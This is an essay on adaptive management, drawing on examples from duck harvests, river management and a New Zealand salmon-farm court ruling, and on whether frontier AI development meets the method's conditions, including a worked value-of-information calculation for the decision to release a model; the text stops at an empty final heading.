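# The conditions for adaptive management, and whether frontier AI development meets them

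## How adaptive management works

Adaptive management is a method for managing a system that nobody fully understands. The manager acts, monitors the outcome against predictions written down beforehand, and uses the comparison to choose the next action. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and wildlife, and U.S. federal agencies have since applied it to dams, wetlands, prairies and hunting seasons. More recently, several writers have proposed managing the development of advanced AI in a similar way. Practitioners in natural resource management think the method suits only some problems, and they have published lists of the conditions a problem should meet. Whether AI development is a suitable problem depends on parts of the method that its usual slogan, "learning by doing", leaves out.

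The term "adaptive management" goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling. According to Holling and Sundstrom's *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (2015), it came up on a flight over Managua, Nicaragua, shortly after an earthquake there. Holling had been reading that survivors got more help from extended families than from the city's formal facilities, and this seemed similar to how ecosystems recover from a shock. Holling and colleagues published the term in the 1978 book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, and Carl Walters, a central partner in the work, set out the methods in a 1986 book.

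In 1957, the fisheries scientists Beverton and Holt had already pointed out that a new fishing rule changes the fishery, and that regulators can learn from the change what they didn't know when they wrote the rule. Holling's group then added a procedure. Scientists and officials met in workshops and built simulation models that included competing guesses about what they didn't know. They ran the models, dropped the guesses that made no difference to the result, and kept the rest as questions for research. Holling and Sundstrom describe the aim as "safe to fail experiments" on large systems that someone has to manage anyway.

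### The cycle, step by step

Duck hunting in the United States is a good place to watch the method at work. Every year the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, a federal agency, limits the length of the duck season and the number of birds a hunter may take in a day, and the states pick their own seasons within those limits. The Service can't put the decision off, and it has never known exactly what hunting does to the number of ducks. In 1995 it adopted a program called adaptive harvest management to deal with this. Two guides from the Department of the Interior, the Service's parent department, use the program as an example: *Adaptive Management* by Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009), which lays out the procedure, and a companion volume of applications, Williams and Brown's *Adaptive Management* (2012). The steps go like this:

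1. State the objective. For ducks it is the largest harvest over the long term that is consistent with the population goals in a plan for North American waterfowl. "Long-term" matters here, since an agency that maximised this year's harvest would have little to hunt later. The objective also has to be something one can measure. Williams and colleagues would accept "increase the diversity of amphibians in this watershed by 25 percent", but they class "improve water quality" as a statement of purpose, too vague to guide a choice.

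2. List the possible actions. The Service chooses among restrictive, moderate and liberal packages of rules, with outright closure as a fourth possibility. The short list helps with learning: a few widely spaced harvest rates produce effects that a survey can tell apart, and a dozen similar ones don't.

3. Write down rival models that predict what each action will do. In the program's original design there were four, built from two disagreements. One was about survival: do hunting deaths come on top of other deaths, or would many of those birds have died over the winter anyway? The other was about breeding: how much does reproduction fall off when the population is already large? Two answers to each question make four combinations, and each combination gives its own forecast of next spring's population under each package. Each model also carries a weight, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses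 how much the managers currently trust it.

4. Act. A technical group of biologists calculates which package should do best over the long run, given the number of breeding ducks, the state of their habitat and the current weights. The Service then proposes rules, takes comments and announces its decision.

5. Monitor. Each spring, crews survey more than 5 million square kilometres of breeding habitat along 89,000 kilometres of flight lines, and ground teams check part of the route to estimate how many birds the aircraft missed. Williams and Brown also describe the banding of over 350,000 birds a year, a questionnaire that 30,000 to 35,000 hunters fill in, and some 8,000 hunters who post in wings or tails so that biologists can work out the species and ages of the birds shot.

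6. Update belief in the models. Those that forecast the count well gain weight, and the others lose it.

7. Choose again, with the new count and the new weights.

In a second, slower loop, the managers periodically ask whether the objective, the list of actions or the models need changing. The guides call the combination of the two loops "double-loop" learning. They warn against running the slower loop too often, because if the goals change as fast as the actions do, nobody can tell which change produced which result.

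### Updating belief in the models

Step 6 is the part that most people who say "we learn and adapt" don't have. It uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about revising beliefs on new evidence:

new weight of a model = old weight × likelihood of the data under that model, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one

The likelihood is how probable the observed count would be if the model were right. In a simplified case, managers trust two models equally, so each starts at 0.5. Under this year's rules, model A predicts 8 million ducks next spring and model B predicts 10 million. The count is 9.5 million, with a standard error (the typical size of the survey's error) of 1 million. If survey errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the count and the prediction, in standard errors.

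- Model A missed by 1.5 standard errors, which gives exp(−1.125), or about 0.32.
- Model B missed by 0.5, which gives exp(−0.125), or about 0.88.
- Multiplying each by 0.5 and rescaling gives 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B.

One year of data moves the managers from equal confidence in the two models to roughly three-to-one in favour of B. They keep using both models but give B's forecasts more weight. A second year like the first would move the weights to about 0.12 for A and 0.88 for B.

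How much the rule changes the weights depends on the precision of the survey and the difference between the models' predictions. With a less precise survey, say one with a standard error of 3 million, the same count of 9.5 million would leave the weights at 0.47 and 0.53, and managers would have learned almost nothing that year. If A and B had both predicted 9 million, no count could have favored one over the other, however precise the survey.

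More data also won't fix the weights when every model on the list is wrong. Suppose the count had been 6 million. Model A would have missed by two standard errors, yet its weight would be above 0.99 because model B would have missed by four. The rule only divides weight among the listed models, so most of it goes to the least wrong one. The outer loop exists in large part because it is the only place where someone can add a model that nobody had thought of.

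### What the duck program has learned

Between 1995 and 2007, the evidence favoured some models over others, so their weights changed, and the recommended harvest policy changed as a result. Williams and Brown call this change in policy "a striking example" of the method working in practice, though their verdict isn't neutral, because Williams had been writing about the program since the year it began.

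The design has since changed. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's yearly technical report, *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the main mallard forecasts now come from population models whose key parameters the Service re-estimates every year from the accumulated data. Learning about these mallards now means making those estimates more precise, rather than comparing four models. The protocols for black ducks, eastern mallards and scaup (a kind of diving duck) still use model weights. The outer loop has also led to new rules for the Atlantic states, where general duck regulations now depend on four other duck populations, and to a new interim strategy for pintails, adopted for the 2025 season after several years of analysis.

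The report based its recommendations for that season on the 2024 survey results of 6.61 million mallards in the middle of the continent and 5.16 million ponds. It recommended the liberal package on all four of the country's migration routes, under which hunters were expected to kill about 11 percent of the adult male mallards in the mid-continent population. For scaup, which numbered 4.07 million, it recommended the restrictive package. The method for turning a count into a recommendation existed before the survey, so nobody at the Service had to argue from scratch about whether 6.61 million mallards was a lot.

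Hunters still argue about how hunting rules affect duck numbers. In a recent season outlook from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation organisation, panelists disputed claims that modern rules are to blame for falling numbers. They said the data point to water on the prairies as a far bigger influence on yearly changes than current harvests, which are still sustainable according to the program's models. The outlook forecasts liberal seasons again for 2027–28. This is probably the right policy, but a long run of liberal seasons limits what the program can learn about the effects of moderate ones.

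About a year passes between a count and the hunting it governs. The status report that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) published this September, for example, is meant to inform the 2027–28 season. Under the old process, the agency had to publish at least four rulemaking documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 the last of them came out, on average, seven days before the season opened. In June the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) issued a rule that would replace this process with a memorandum every three years. The rule was to take effect in late August unless serious objections arrived. It keeps the annual monitoring and harvest decisions, and requires an earlier memorandum whenever the decision framework calls for a change.

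### Trial and error, and the two forms of the method

Models help an agency learn more than it would by simply trying something and changing course if it fails. Suppose the Service had no models and shortened the season after a bad count, and ducks recovered the next year. The cause could have been the shorter season or rain. Without a forecast that allowed for the ponds, the Service could not tell which, and it may spend a decade shortening seasons in dry years and crediting its policy for recoveries in wet ones. Williams and Brown grant that trial and error has often improved management, but they object that managers learn slowly from it and that a failure gives no guidance about what to try next. Rival models provide that guidance because a result that counts against one model counts in favour of another, which already has a prediction for every remaining option.

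By this standard, much of what people call adaptive management doesn't qualify. Williams and colleagues write that monitoring a system and occasionally changing the policy is not enough, and that changing direction whenever a policy seems to fail can even be maladaptive. Adaptive management also has a weaker track record than the phrase's popularity would suggest. Williams and Brown (2013), in an article also titled *Adaptive Management*, acknowledged relatively few success stories after 40 years of application.

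Adaptive management can be passive or active. In the passive form, the manager follows the policy that currently seems best and updates it as monitoring data come in, so learning is a by-product. In the active form, the manager chooses actions partly as experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, and may accept worse results now to make better decisions later.

Suppose models A and B predict 8 and 10 million ducks after a liberal hunting season, but both predict 9 million after a moderate one. Only the liberal season can show which model is right. A passive manager ignores this and chooses whichever season looks better given the current weights on the models. An active manager counts the information as a benefit of the liberal season, and might choose it even if it looked slightly worse otherwise.

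Active management can also try several things at once in different places, as the U.S. Forest Service did when it compared ways of managing the land after the Biscuit Fire in Oregon. People use "active" and "passive" differently, and Williams and Brown treat the difference as a matter of how much weight the objectives give to reducing uncertainty. By that measure, the mallard program today looks closer to passive, because it maximises harvest and re-estimates its parameters along the way.

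### Carrying the method over to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The word "model" has different meanings in ecology and AI. In ecology, a model is a hypothesis about the system under management, whereas in AI the model is the system itself, a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical parameters that developers set by training it on data.

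People reach a hosted model through its developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. Alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

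Iterative deployment is a developer's practice of releasing successive models to the public in steps, so that it can learn from their use before taking the next step. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links measured capabilities or risks to required safeguards.

Frontier AI development appears to resemble the duck program. Model releases are like hunting seasons, evaluations and user reports are like the spring survey, and a safety framework is a bit like the rule that sets hunting regulations from the survey count.

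Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) borrow most explicitly from adaptive management, in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that AI systems behave like other complex systems, with abrupt changes, feedback loops and failures that cascade from one network into another, and that neither engineers nor officials can reliably forecast what the next system will do. So they want policymakers to draw on adaptive management from environmental governance and replace static rules with processes that respond to new information.

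Their version is looser than the Interior Department's. They observe that existing frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, provide for revision without specifying what information would prompt it. They think this openness may on balance be an advantage, since no rulebook can anticipate everything. In the duck program, by contrast, the actions, the predictions and the response to each count are all written down in advance.

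Some related proposals draw less on the ecological literature. Anka Reuel and Trond Undheim argued in 2024 for "adaptive governance" of generative AI, in which the rules and the technology evolve together. They contrast this with one-off disclosure and registration requirements, and acknowledge that it could invite weak oversight or industry capture. Holden Karnofsky, writing the same year for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, favoured publishing rough if-then commitments early and improving them over time. Under such a commitment, a developer adds a given safeguard or holds back if its model shows a given dangerous capability.

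OpenAI has long described its releases as iterative deployment. In a 2025 statement on safety, it argued that AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

All of these proposals adopt the loop of acting, watching and revising, but they leave open whether frontier AI meets the conditions under which that loop works. Kolt and colleagues themselves give a reason for doubt. They write that by the time anyone properly understands what an AI system can do and what it has done in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They propose acting earlier, on incomplete evidence. Duck managers rarely face that choice, because they can count the ducks again next spring and will probably still find several million.

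## The published lists of conditions

Some of the sharpest doubts about where adaptive management works came from Walters, who helped develop the method. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviews 25 planning exercises he took part in during 20 years of helping agencies design adaptive programs for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large-scale management experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners couldn't devise a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either disappeared without producing anything or got stuck in building and refining models.

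These are Walters's own cases, not a survey of the field. But he had no motive to make the method look bad, and others saw much the same thing. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, concluded that the method had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way of learning about ecosystems. McFadden, Hiller and Tyre (2011), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches*, sorted journal articles by how far each had got with the method, and included a category for those that used the term merely as a catch phrase.

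Walters blamed people and institutions. Agencies kept paying for more detailed simulations because they believed a good enough model would make field experiments unnecessary. They saw experiments as too expensive, or too dangerous for sensitive species. Researchers and managers protected their existing programs. Environmental interests fought among themselves, most bitterly where an endangered species had done well under the old management and restoring the ecosystem would threaten it.

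Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006), in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, repeated Walters's count but offered a different explanation. They suspected that the method was mostly sound and that agencies were applying it to the wrong problems. In their experience, it appealed for bad reasons to senior officials who wanted a respectable way to postpone hard decisions, and to biologists who wanted to run costly experiments with little thought for anything else people cared about. If they are right, the remedy is to screen problems before starting, and several authors have published lists for doing so.

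### The Interior Department's nine questions

The 2009 guide by Williams, Szaro and Shapiro opens with a one-page *Problem-Scoping Key for Adaptive Management*. A manager works down nine questions:

1. Does someone have to make a management decision?
2. Can the managers engage the stakeholders, meaning the people and groups with an interest in the outcome?
3. Can they state the objectives explicitly?
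4. Does uncertainty about the effects of management confound the decision?
5. Can they represent the system, and the effects of managing it, in models?
6. Can they design monitoring that informs the decision?
7. Can they measure progress toward the objectives?
8. Can they adjust their actions in response to what they learn?
9. Does the whole process fit within the law?

A "no" to any of these questions means that another approach is probably more suitable. Managers who answer "no" on uncertainty already know what their actions will do, so they can go ahead. A "no" on stakeholders makes the process unlikely to work well, and a "no" on objectives or on the freedom to adjust makes adaptive management "not possible".

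In the guide, Williams and colleagues start from two conditions that they find in every thoughtful analysis. There must be a mandate to act despite the uncertainty, because otherwise an agency can always wait for more research or do nothing. The agency must also have the capacity and commitment to keep a program going for years, because the early investment in learning improves decisions only later.

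They then add six more conditions:

- The choice must be a real one, between options that differ substantially in their effects and that are feasible both legally and politically.
- There must be a chance to apply what managers learn, which usually means a repeated decision. The learning also has to arrive in time. In forestry, the response to an action may not be measurable for decades.
- The objectives must be clear and measurable, and the stakeholders must agree on them.
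- The value of information must be high.
- Managers must be able to express their uncertainty as a set of competing models that data can test.
- Monitoring must have a reasonable prospect of reducing the uncertainty.

The value of information is how much better the expected result would be if managers could settle a question before deciding. Suppose that a liberal duck season would give a long-run harvest of 10 units if model A is right and 4 if model B is right, while a moderate season would give 6 and 8. If managers trust the two models equally, each season has an expected harvest of 7. If they learned which model was right before deciding, they would choose the liberal season under A and the moderate one under B, for an average of 9, so the information is worth 2 units. If the liberal season's harvest under B were 9 instead of 4, the liberal season would be best under either model, and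 the information would be worth nothing, however unsure the managers were. Uncertainty is almost universal in resource management, so requiring that information have value excludes far more problems than requiring only that uncertainty exist.

In their guide, Williams and colleagues respond to the common objection that the data are too sparse for models. They argue that the method is most valuable when data are sparse, because managers who don't write down their models will act on the ones in their heads, which nobody will test.

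Finally, the guide has a list of situations that disqualify a problem:

- The decision comes only once. The example is the removal of a dam on a large river. An agency with many dams, however, can apply what it learns from removing one to its decisions about the rest.
- Monitoring can't help, because the system changes faster than anyone can survey it, because nobody can design a test of the hypotheses, or because nobody has firmly committed the money.
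- The parties have an irresolvable conflict over the objectives or the options.
- The manager has too little influence on the outcome. An agency may run a small area surrounded by private land, for instance, where the neighbours' choices swamp its own.
- The worst case is unacceptable to the stakeholders, as when an action could wipe out an extremely rare species.

Releasing an open-weight AI model is like removing a dam in that the developer can't undo it. A developer that makes many such releases is in the same position as the agency with many dams.

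The condition about worst cases is less strict than its place on the list suggests. Williams and colleagues say that managers of rare or fragile resources shouldn't automatically rule out adaptive management. Managers should also consider the danger of doing nothing, and they can set thresholds that keep the worst case from happening. Where uncertainty and risk are both high, Williams and colleagues think the best approach may well be an adaptive one that includes pessimistic models and penalizes bad outcomes very heavily.

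The guide also explains why adaptive management worked so well for duck hunting. The Fish and Wildlife Service started its program with stakeholders already involved and with long-running surveys, well-developed models and a working decision process already in place, which is true of very few problems.

### Degrees of difficulty

Gregory and colleagues prefer ratings to a pass mark. They put 15 questions in four groups:

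- *Scale.* Will verified results arrive in time for the decision? If the problem is very large, can managers test on a part of it and scale up? Have they allowed for outside trends that could blur the results?
- *Uncertainty.* Have they narrowed the work to the unknowns most likely to change a decision? Is there deep structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which model of the system is right at all, and a plan for surprises? How much depends on rare random events? How confident are the experts in their own assessments?
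- *Costs, benefits and risks.* Can managers explain the costs and benefits to everyone affected? Will the information be strong enough to make a difference? Does the plan serve several goals, or only the scientists'? Are there stopping rules to limit the damage from a failed trial?
- *Institutional support.* Do the leaders back the method? Can the agency change course, and does it have staff who can do the statistics? Does an experiment involve "taboo" trade-offs, exchanges that some stakeholders regard as wrong at any price?

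A manager rates each aspect of the problem as not difficult, an acceptable challenge, or a significant challenge, especially for the active form of the method. Unlike a yes-or-no key, these ratings can show that a problem suits only the passive form, or an experiment on a small part of it.

Gregory and colleagues tried their questions on four cases that they invented but modelled on real ones, so the ratings are their own judgments rather than results from the field.

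The easiest case is a trial of fertilizers on tree seedlings in logged areas. Foresters can assign treatments at random, repeat them on many plots and see the result in two or three years. The trial is not controversial. It requires only enough staff time and an effect large enough to justify the work. Gregory and colleagues see no significant obstacle to a full active program.

The salmon case is harder. Two endangered species live below a hydroelectric dam, and managers must choose among restoration plans, including changes to the flow of water. An active design might test three or four flow levels for up to four years each, which could take 12 to 16 years, and replication would double that. Rules for stopping once the first trials give a clear enough answer would help. The bigger obstacle is that many people won't accept experiments on an endangered species. So Gregory and colleagues recommend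 the passive form for the dam, in which managers pick their best-guess flow, state the hypotheses behind it, monitor intensively and decide in advance which results will trigger which changes. Active experiments might still work on a smaller question, such as how logging or housing affects water quality, if managers can find pairs of similar side valleys to compare.

The third case concerns a town at the edge of a forest, where managers want to know whether thinning, mechanical clearing or prescribed burning best reduces the danger of wildfire. They can design a good experiment, but they won't learn much until a fire comes. It might come partway through the treatments, 50 years afterward or never, and it might burn some plots and miss others. A true experiment would also knowingly leave some neighbourhoods in more danger than others. Gregory and colleagues think a passive program might still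 be worth it, because the problem is important and managers could at least use the hypotheses to decide what to monitor.

In the hardest case, planners have to decide where parks, farms and forestry should go across a whole region as the climate changes. Ecosystems take decades to respond, and the region is too large to have a comparable control. Gregory and colleagues think that scale alone rules out a full active program and that even the passive form would face significant challenges. They point to the Columbia River basin and the Florida Everglades, where agencies adopted adaptive management as a guiding philosophy at a similar scale without clear hypotheses, monitoring triggers or agreement on what any result would mean for policy.

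With each step from the seedlings to the regional plan, the managers know less and the stakes get higher, so learning would be worth more. Learning also gets harder, because results take longer, controls disappear, chance events matter more, and more people hold a veto.

Earlier authors had advised keeping adaptive management for small, simple problems with few agencies and little risk to any species. Gregory and colleagues object that the problems where managers most need help with uncertainty are large and messy. An endangered species is often the reason for considering the method, but its presence also makes experiments unacceptable. They conclude that adaptive management may be hardest to apply where people need it most.

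Walters also replied that the objection to experiments assumes that a safe baseline policy exists, and often none does. Every option, including doing nothing, has uncertain consequences. I think this is a good argument against treating a failed condition as proof that some other policy is safer, but it doesn't make learning possible. The regional planners, for example, need knowledge far more than the foresters do, but they still have only one region to experiment on.

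### Doremus on learning in time

In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus (2011) complained that policy scholars argued about how to do adaptive management but seldom about whether to do it. Doremus set aside whether managers want to learn and whether anyone can make them learn. Those questions don't matter if learning isn't feasible even for managers acting in good faith.

Her list has three conditions:

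1. There must be a gap in information that matters to the choice.
2. It must seem possible to fill the gap on a time scale that is useful to managers.
3. It must seem possible to adjust the initial decision in response.

Unless all three are present "to some degree", Doremus calls adaptive management a "non-starter".

The first condition rarely excludes a case, because managers nearly always lack important knowledge. The second contains what she calls a conundrum. If managers know so little at the start that they need adaptive management, why expect them to learn fast enough to correct their mistakes?

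She says it depends on why they don't know. Nobody is sure how climate change will alter rainfall in California, but people who keep measuring it will slowly find out. It is harder to learn how farming practices affect pollution in the Chesapeake Bay, where scientists expect to need at least nine years to see the effect of a change. In the much larger area that drains into the Gulf of Mexico, that could take decades. The hardest things to learn about are those that nobody has thought to look for. Biologists trying to save the marbled murrelet, a seabird that nests in old forests, concentrated on logging for years before a university group found evidence that a poorer diet at sea might also be hurting it.

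The third condition is that neither law nor practical circumstances lock in the first decision. Like the Interior guide, Doremus makes an exception for permanent decisions that come in a series, such as permits to fill wetlands, because the effects of one decision can inform the next. There must also be other policies to switch to.

A problem that meets all three conditions must still pass a second stage, a rough comparison of costs and benefits. Managers set out their goals and a model of the system, estimate how much learning would improve their decisions, and subtract the cost of monitoring and the extra years of controversy. The numbers needn't be precise, but Doremus wants them in writing. She also suggests review by outside experts, preferably ones who return every year, when the resource is very valuable, the uncertainty very high or the politics very bitter.

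Doremus disagrees with the Interior Department on two points. She doesn't count stakeholder collaboration as an essential part of the method, because collaboration is one way of making decisions and has no necessary connection to learning. She also thinks that goals must come from outside the process, whereas the Interior Department lets the slower loop revise the objectives. She argues that what to protect, and how much to give up for it, is a political question. Adaptive programs make decisions in technical meetings that few citizens can attend or follow, so she thinks the people in those meetings should be able to revise the measures of success but not the goals.

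She also points out that a failed condition can sometimes be repaired. Few of the sewage plants and factories that discharge into the Mississippi measure the nutrients in their effluent, so scientists have to guess at that share of the pollution in the Gulf. Part of this uncertainty exists because regulators have not required the measurements, although they already have the power to do so when each permit comes up for renewal.

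### The salmon farm test

A court has had to decide whether a real project met conditions like these. In 2011 the New Zealand King Salmon company applied to set up nine salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sheltered waterways. Fish feed adds nitrogen to the water, and a government-appointed board of inquiry found that it would be an ecological disaster if the Sounds became lastingly overloaded with nutrients. Experts thought this unlikely, but they had little baseline data, and nobody had modelled the farms at their maximum feed levels. The board still approved four farms under an adaptive management regime, and a group called Sustain Our Sounds appealed.

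New Zealand's coastal policy requires a precautionary approach where effects are uncertain and potentially serious. So in *Sustain Our Sounds Inc v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Ltd* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide when adaptive management counts as a precautionary approach and when the regulator must forbid the activity until it knows more.

The judges first said that adaptive management can be considered only if there is enough evidence to give reasonable assurance that it will sufficiently reduce the uncertainty and adequately manage the remaining risk. They added, borrowing a phrase from an Australian judge, that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach.

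Past the threshold, a regulator weighs four things: how grave the risk is, how important the activity is, how uncertain the effects are, and how far an adaptive regime would diminish both the risk and the uncertainty. The judges called the question of how far the regime would help the vital part of the test. To answer it they adopted four criteria from the board, "at least in this case":

- good baseline information about the environment;
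- effective monitoring of harm, using appropriate indicators;
- thresholds that trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging;
- effects that the operator can remedy before they become irreversible.

The court found that the board was entitled to consider the criteria met, and dismissed the appeal over three of the farms. Its reasons show what it takes to meet the criteria. The company lacked baseline data, which would normally have been a bar, but the conditions required it to gather one or two years of data and get the local council's approval of the resulting report before putting any structure in the water. Feed would start low. At the Waitata farm, the initial limit was 3,000 tonnes a year, with a ceiling of 6,000. The company could raise the limit only after it had spent at least three years at the existing one and met every environmental standard. If monitoring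 showed too much enrichment of the seabed, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish. An independent panel reviewed the data at each stage.

The arrangement roughly resembles an AI safety framework, except that an outside council could refuse each step, and pulling back meant doing something every fish farmer knows how to do.

The court was least demanding about reversibility. The board had never explicitly found that the operator could remedy the effects in time. The judges treated that finding as implicit in the board's approval of the conditions, though they referred to expert evidence on the point. Sustain Our Sounds also doubted that the monitoring and remedies would work in practice. The judges replied that the board made no legal error in relying on people to carry out the conditions properly. That is reasonable for an appeal court, but it means the judgment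 is not evidence that the regime would work.

### Seven conditions

The lists overlap heavily. The questions about rival models and the value of information both concern whether learning is possible and useful. Stakeholder engagement matters mostly because people have to agree on goals, and an institution needs leadership, funding, staff and legal authority to act on what it learns. Merging the overlapping items leaves seven conditions.

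| Condition | Question | Absolute or a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible uncertainty | Is there something important that managers don't know and could find out? | Absolute that there be some; degree after that |
| Timely monitoring | Will managers see the effects of an action in time for the next decision? | Mostly absolute |
| Reversibility | Can they undo an action, or its harm, in time to try something else? | Disputed |
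| Controllability | Do their actions largely determine what happens? | Degree, with a minimum |
| Room to experiment | Can they try different actions at an acceptable risk and compare the results? | Degree |
| Agreed objectives | Do the parties agree on aims that someone can measure? | Mostly absolute |
| Institutions bound to act | Does someone have the power, the means and the duty to change course? | Absolute on the power to adjust; degree on the rest |

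The sources are strictest about objectives, monitoring and the power to adjust. The Interior Department's key rules out adaptive management if any of these is missing, whatever the project's other strengths. Doremus agrees about objectives and adjustment, but notes that detailed monitoring isn't always the best use of limited money. Gregory and colleagues are more lenient on all three. They expect almost any problem to involve several competing objectives, and want the plan to deal openly with the trade-offs.

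Doremus requires uncertainty and some prospect of learning, and then asks how valuable that learning would be. Gregory and colleagues warn that some obstacles, such as dependence on rare chance events, can be impossible to overcome.

The Interior guide's controllability condition requires that management substantially influence the outcome, though how much influence counts as substantial is quite open to argument. Doremus assumes control will be imperfect, since people break rules and nature varies.

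Of the seven conditions, room to experiment is the easiest to do without. Managers who lack it can use passive adaptive management instead, as Gregory and colleagues suggest for the dam and the town. Doremus adds that managers can simulate an experiment first or confine it to part of the system. These alternatives slow learning and leave more uncertainty about what caused what.

The sources disagree most about reversibility. A summary of the Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management*, which Doremus co-wrote, gives an irreversible outcome as an example of where adaptive management doesn't belong. The Interior guide and Doremus's article both allow it for irreversible decisions that come in a series. That exception works for wetlands because losing one leaves the others to manage, but it would not work if a single bad outcome could end the series.

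The New Zealand judges came closest to a rule for such cases, based on both the severity and the likelihood of harm. They wrote that a larger risk of less serious harm may leave room for adaptive management, while even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may rule it out.

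## Can the uncertainty be reduced?

The duck program meets the condition of reducible uncertainty because its surveys help answer a question that affects the choice of hunting season. A manager can be extremely unsure and still fail the condition if the outcome depends on luck, no affordable observation bears on the question, or the answer wouldn't change the decision.

### Numbers, structure and luck

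Parma, Amarasekare and colleagues, in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, use a pesticide to distinguish uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. Suppose laboratory work has established that the pesticide kills each insect with a probability of exactly 0.5. A farmer who sprays 100 insects still can't predict exactly how many will survive. The number will probably fall between 40 and 60, and because this uncertainty is random, no further research will narrow that range.

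Now suppose nobody knows the probability. This is parameter uncertainty, in which the form of the model is settled but the value of a number in it is unknown. More data reduces it. If 55 of 100 insects survive a trial, the true survival rate is probably between 45 and 65 percent. If 550 of 1,000 survive, it is probably between 52 and 58 percent.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model. For example, some insects may be more susceptible than others, or the pesticide may work less well in wet weather. Spraying another thousand insects on the same dry afternoon would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether wet weather makes a difference.

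Passive adaptive management works well under parameter uncertainty. Gregory and colleagues recommend it where managers are confident in the basic model and only need to refine the estimates. They are more cautious about deep structural uncertainty, and they doubt that people who depend on a region's timber or care about its rare species would willingly accept harmful surprises, even if, as enthusiasts for the method say, surprises teach the most. Before managers start, Gregory and colleagues want them to have some confidence that the system could withstand a surprise.

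Random uncertainty can also make it harder to learn about the other two kinds. In the town at the edge of the forest, only a wildfire can show which treatment works, and even a fire may not give a clear answer. If a mild one passes through a thinned plot, the thinning may have helped or the wind may have been light. Gregory and colleagues say that where managers can't confidently attribute an outcome to a treatment, a trial may add little to following the best guess. A longer trial would help, since luck tends to even out, but it would cost more and people might lose patience before it ended.

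Parma and colleagues describe another obstacle, which matters more for AI. Biologists often want to know how the number of young fish joining a population depends on the number of breeding adults. A straight line and a bending curve may fit the data equally well over the narrow range of population sizes biologists have observed, yet predict very different outcomes if the population doubled. More counts within the same range won't show which is right. Managers have to let the population move to a size where the predictions differ, and a policy that keeps it steady near its supposed best level prevents that.

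### What an answer is worth

Managers in the Serengeti were considering a regulated harvest of wildebeest, but nobody knew how strongly dry-season rain affected breeding. Parma and colleagues reproduce a table that we can use to calculate the value of information in this case, which is the expected gain from learning before deciding. Each cell below gives the long-term harvest in thousands of animals, followed by the chance that the herd would fall below 250,000 within 200 years.

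| Share harvested each year | Rain has a weak effect | Intermediate effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87 (2%) | 56 (6%) | 42 (11%) |
| 6% | 85 (10%) | 70 (17%) | 62 (22%) |
| 9% | 74 (31%) | 73 (32%) | 71 (33%) |
| 12% | 66 (53%) | 72 (46%) | 76 (45%) |

If the managers find all three hypotheses equally believable, harvesting 9 percent gives the highest average yield, about 72,700 animals. If they could find out about the rain first, they would choose 3, 9 or 12 percent as the case required, and the average would rise by about 6,000 animals, to about 78,700. Most of the gain comes from the first column, where harvesting 3 percent instead of 9 raises the yield by 18 percent and makes a collapse much less likely.

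The result depends on what the managers want. If they refuse any harvest with more than a 12 percent chance of pushing the herd below 250,000, the best harvest they can accept is 3 percent in every column. Learning about the rain is then worth nothing to them, even though they are as uncertain about it as before.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI release, shown here with illustrative numbers. A developer's new model is safe with probability 0.9 and unsafe with probability 0.1. Releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing an unsafe one loses 200, and holding the model back gives 0.

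- Releasing without further information is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the developer holds the model back and gets 0.
- With perfect information, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Perfect information is therefore worth 9. Real tests make mistakes, so suppose that one wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models and misses a share m of unsafe ones. A developer that releases whatever passes can expect

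0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × m × 200 = 8.55 − 20m

A test that misses 10 percent of unsafe models is worth 6.55, which is most of the value of perfect knowledge. The value falls to zero at a miss rate of about 43 percent. Above that rate, the developer does better to hold the model back even when it passes, so the test doesn't help with this decision, though people may still learn other things from it.

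When an unsafe release would do more damage, a test must be much better before a pass can justify a release. If an unsafe release would lose 2,000 instead of 200, perfect information is still worth 9, because a developer that knew the truth would never release the unsafe model. But the test is now worth something only if it misses fewer than about 4 percent of unsafe models.

As with the ducks, even a perfect test has no value if it can't change the choice. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally capable model with the same fault, so the loss of 200 will happen whether or not this developer holds back. Releasing is then at least as good as holding back in both cases, so the test can't improve the decision.

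Gregory and colleagues remark that people who propose adaptive programs have rarely used this kind of analysis to justify them. AI developers would find the miss rate the hardest number to supply. Researchers can deliberately build unsafe models and count how many a test catches, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed in training.

### What AI developers can measure

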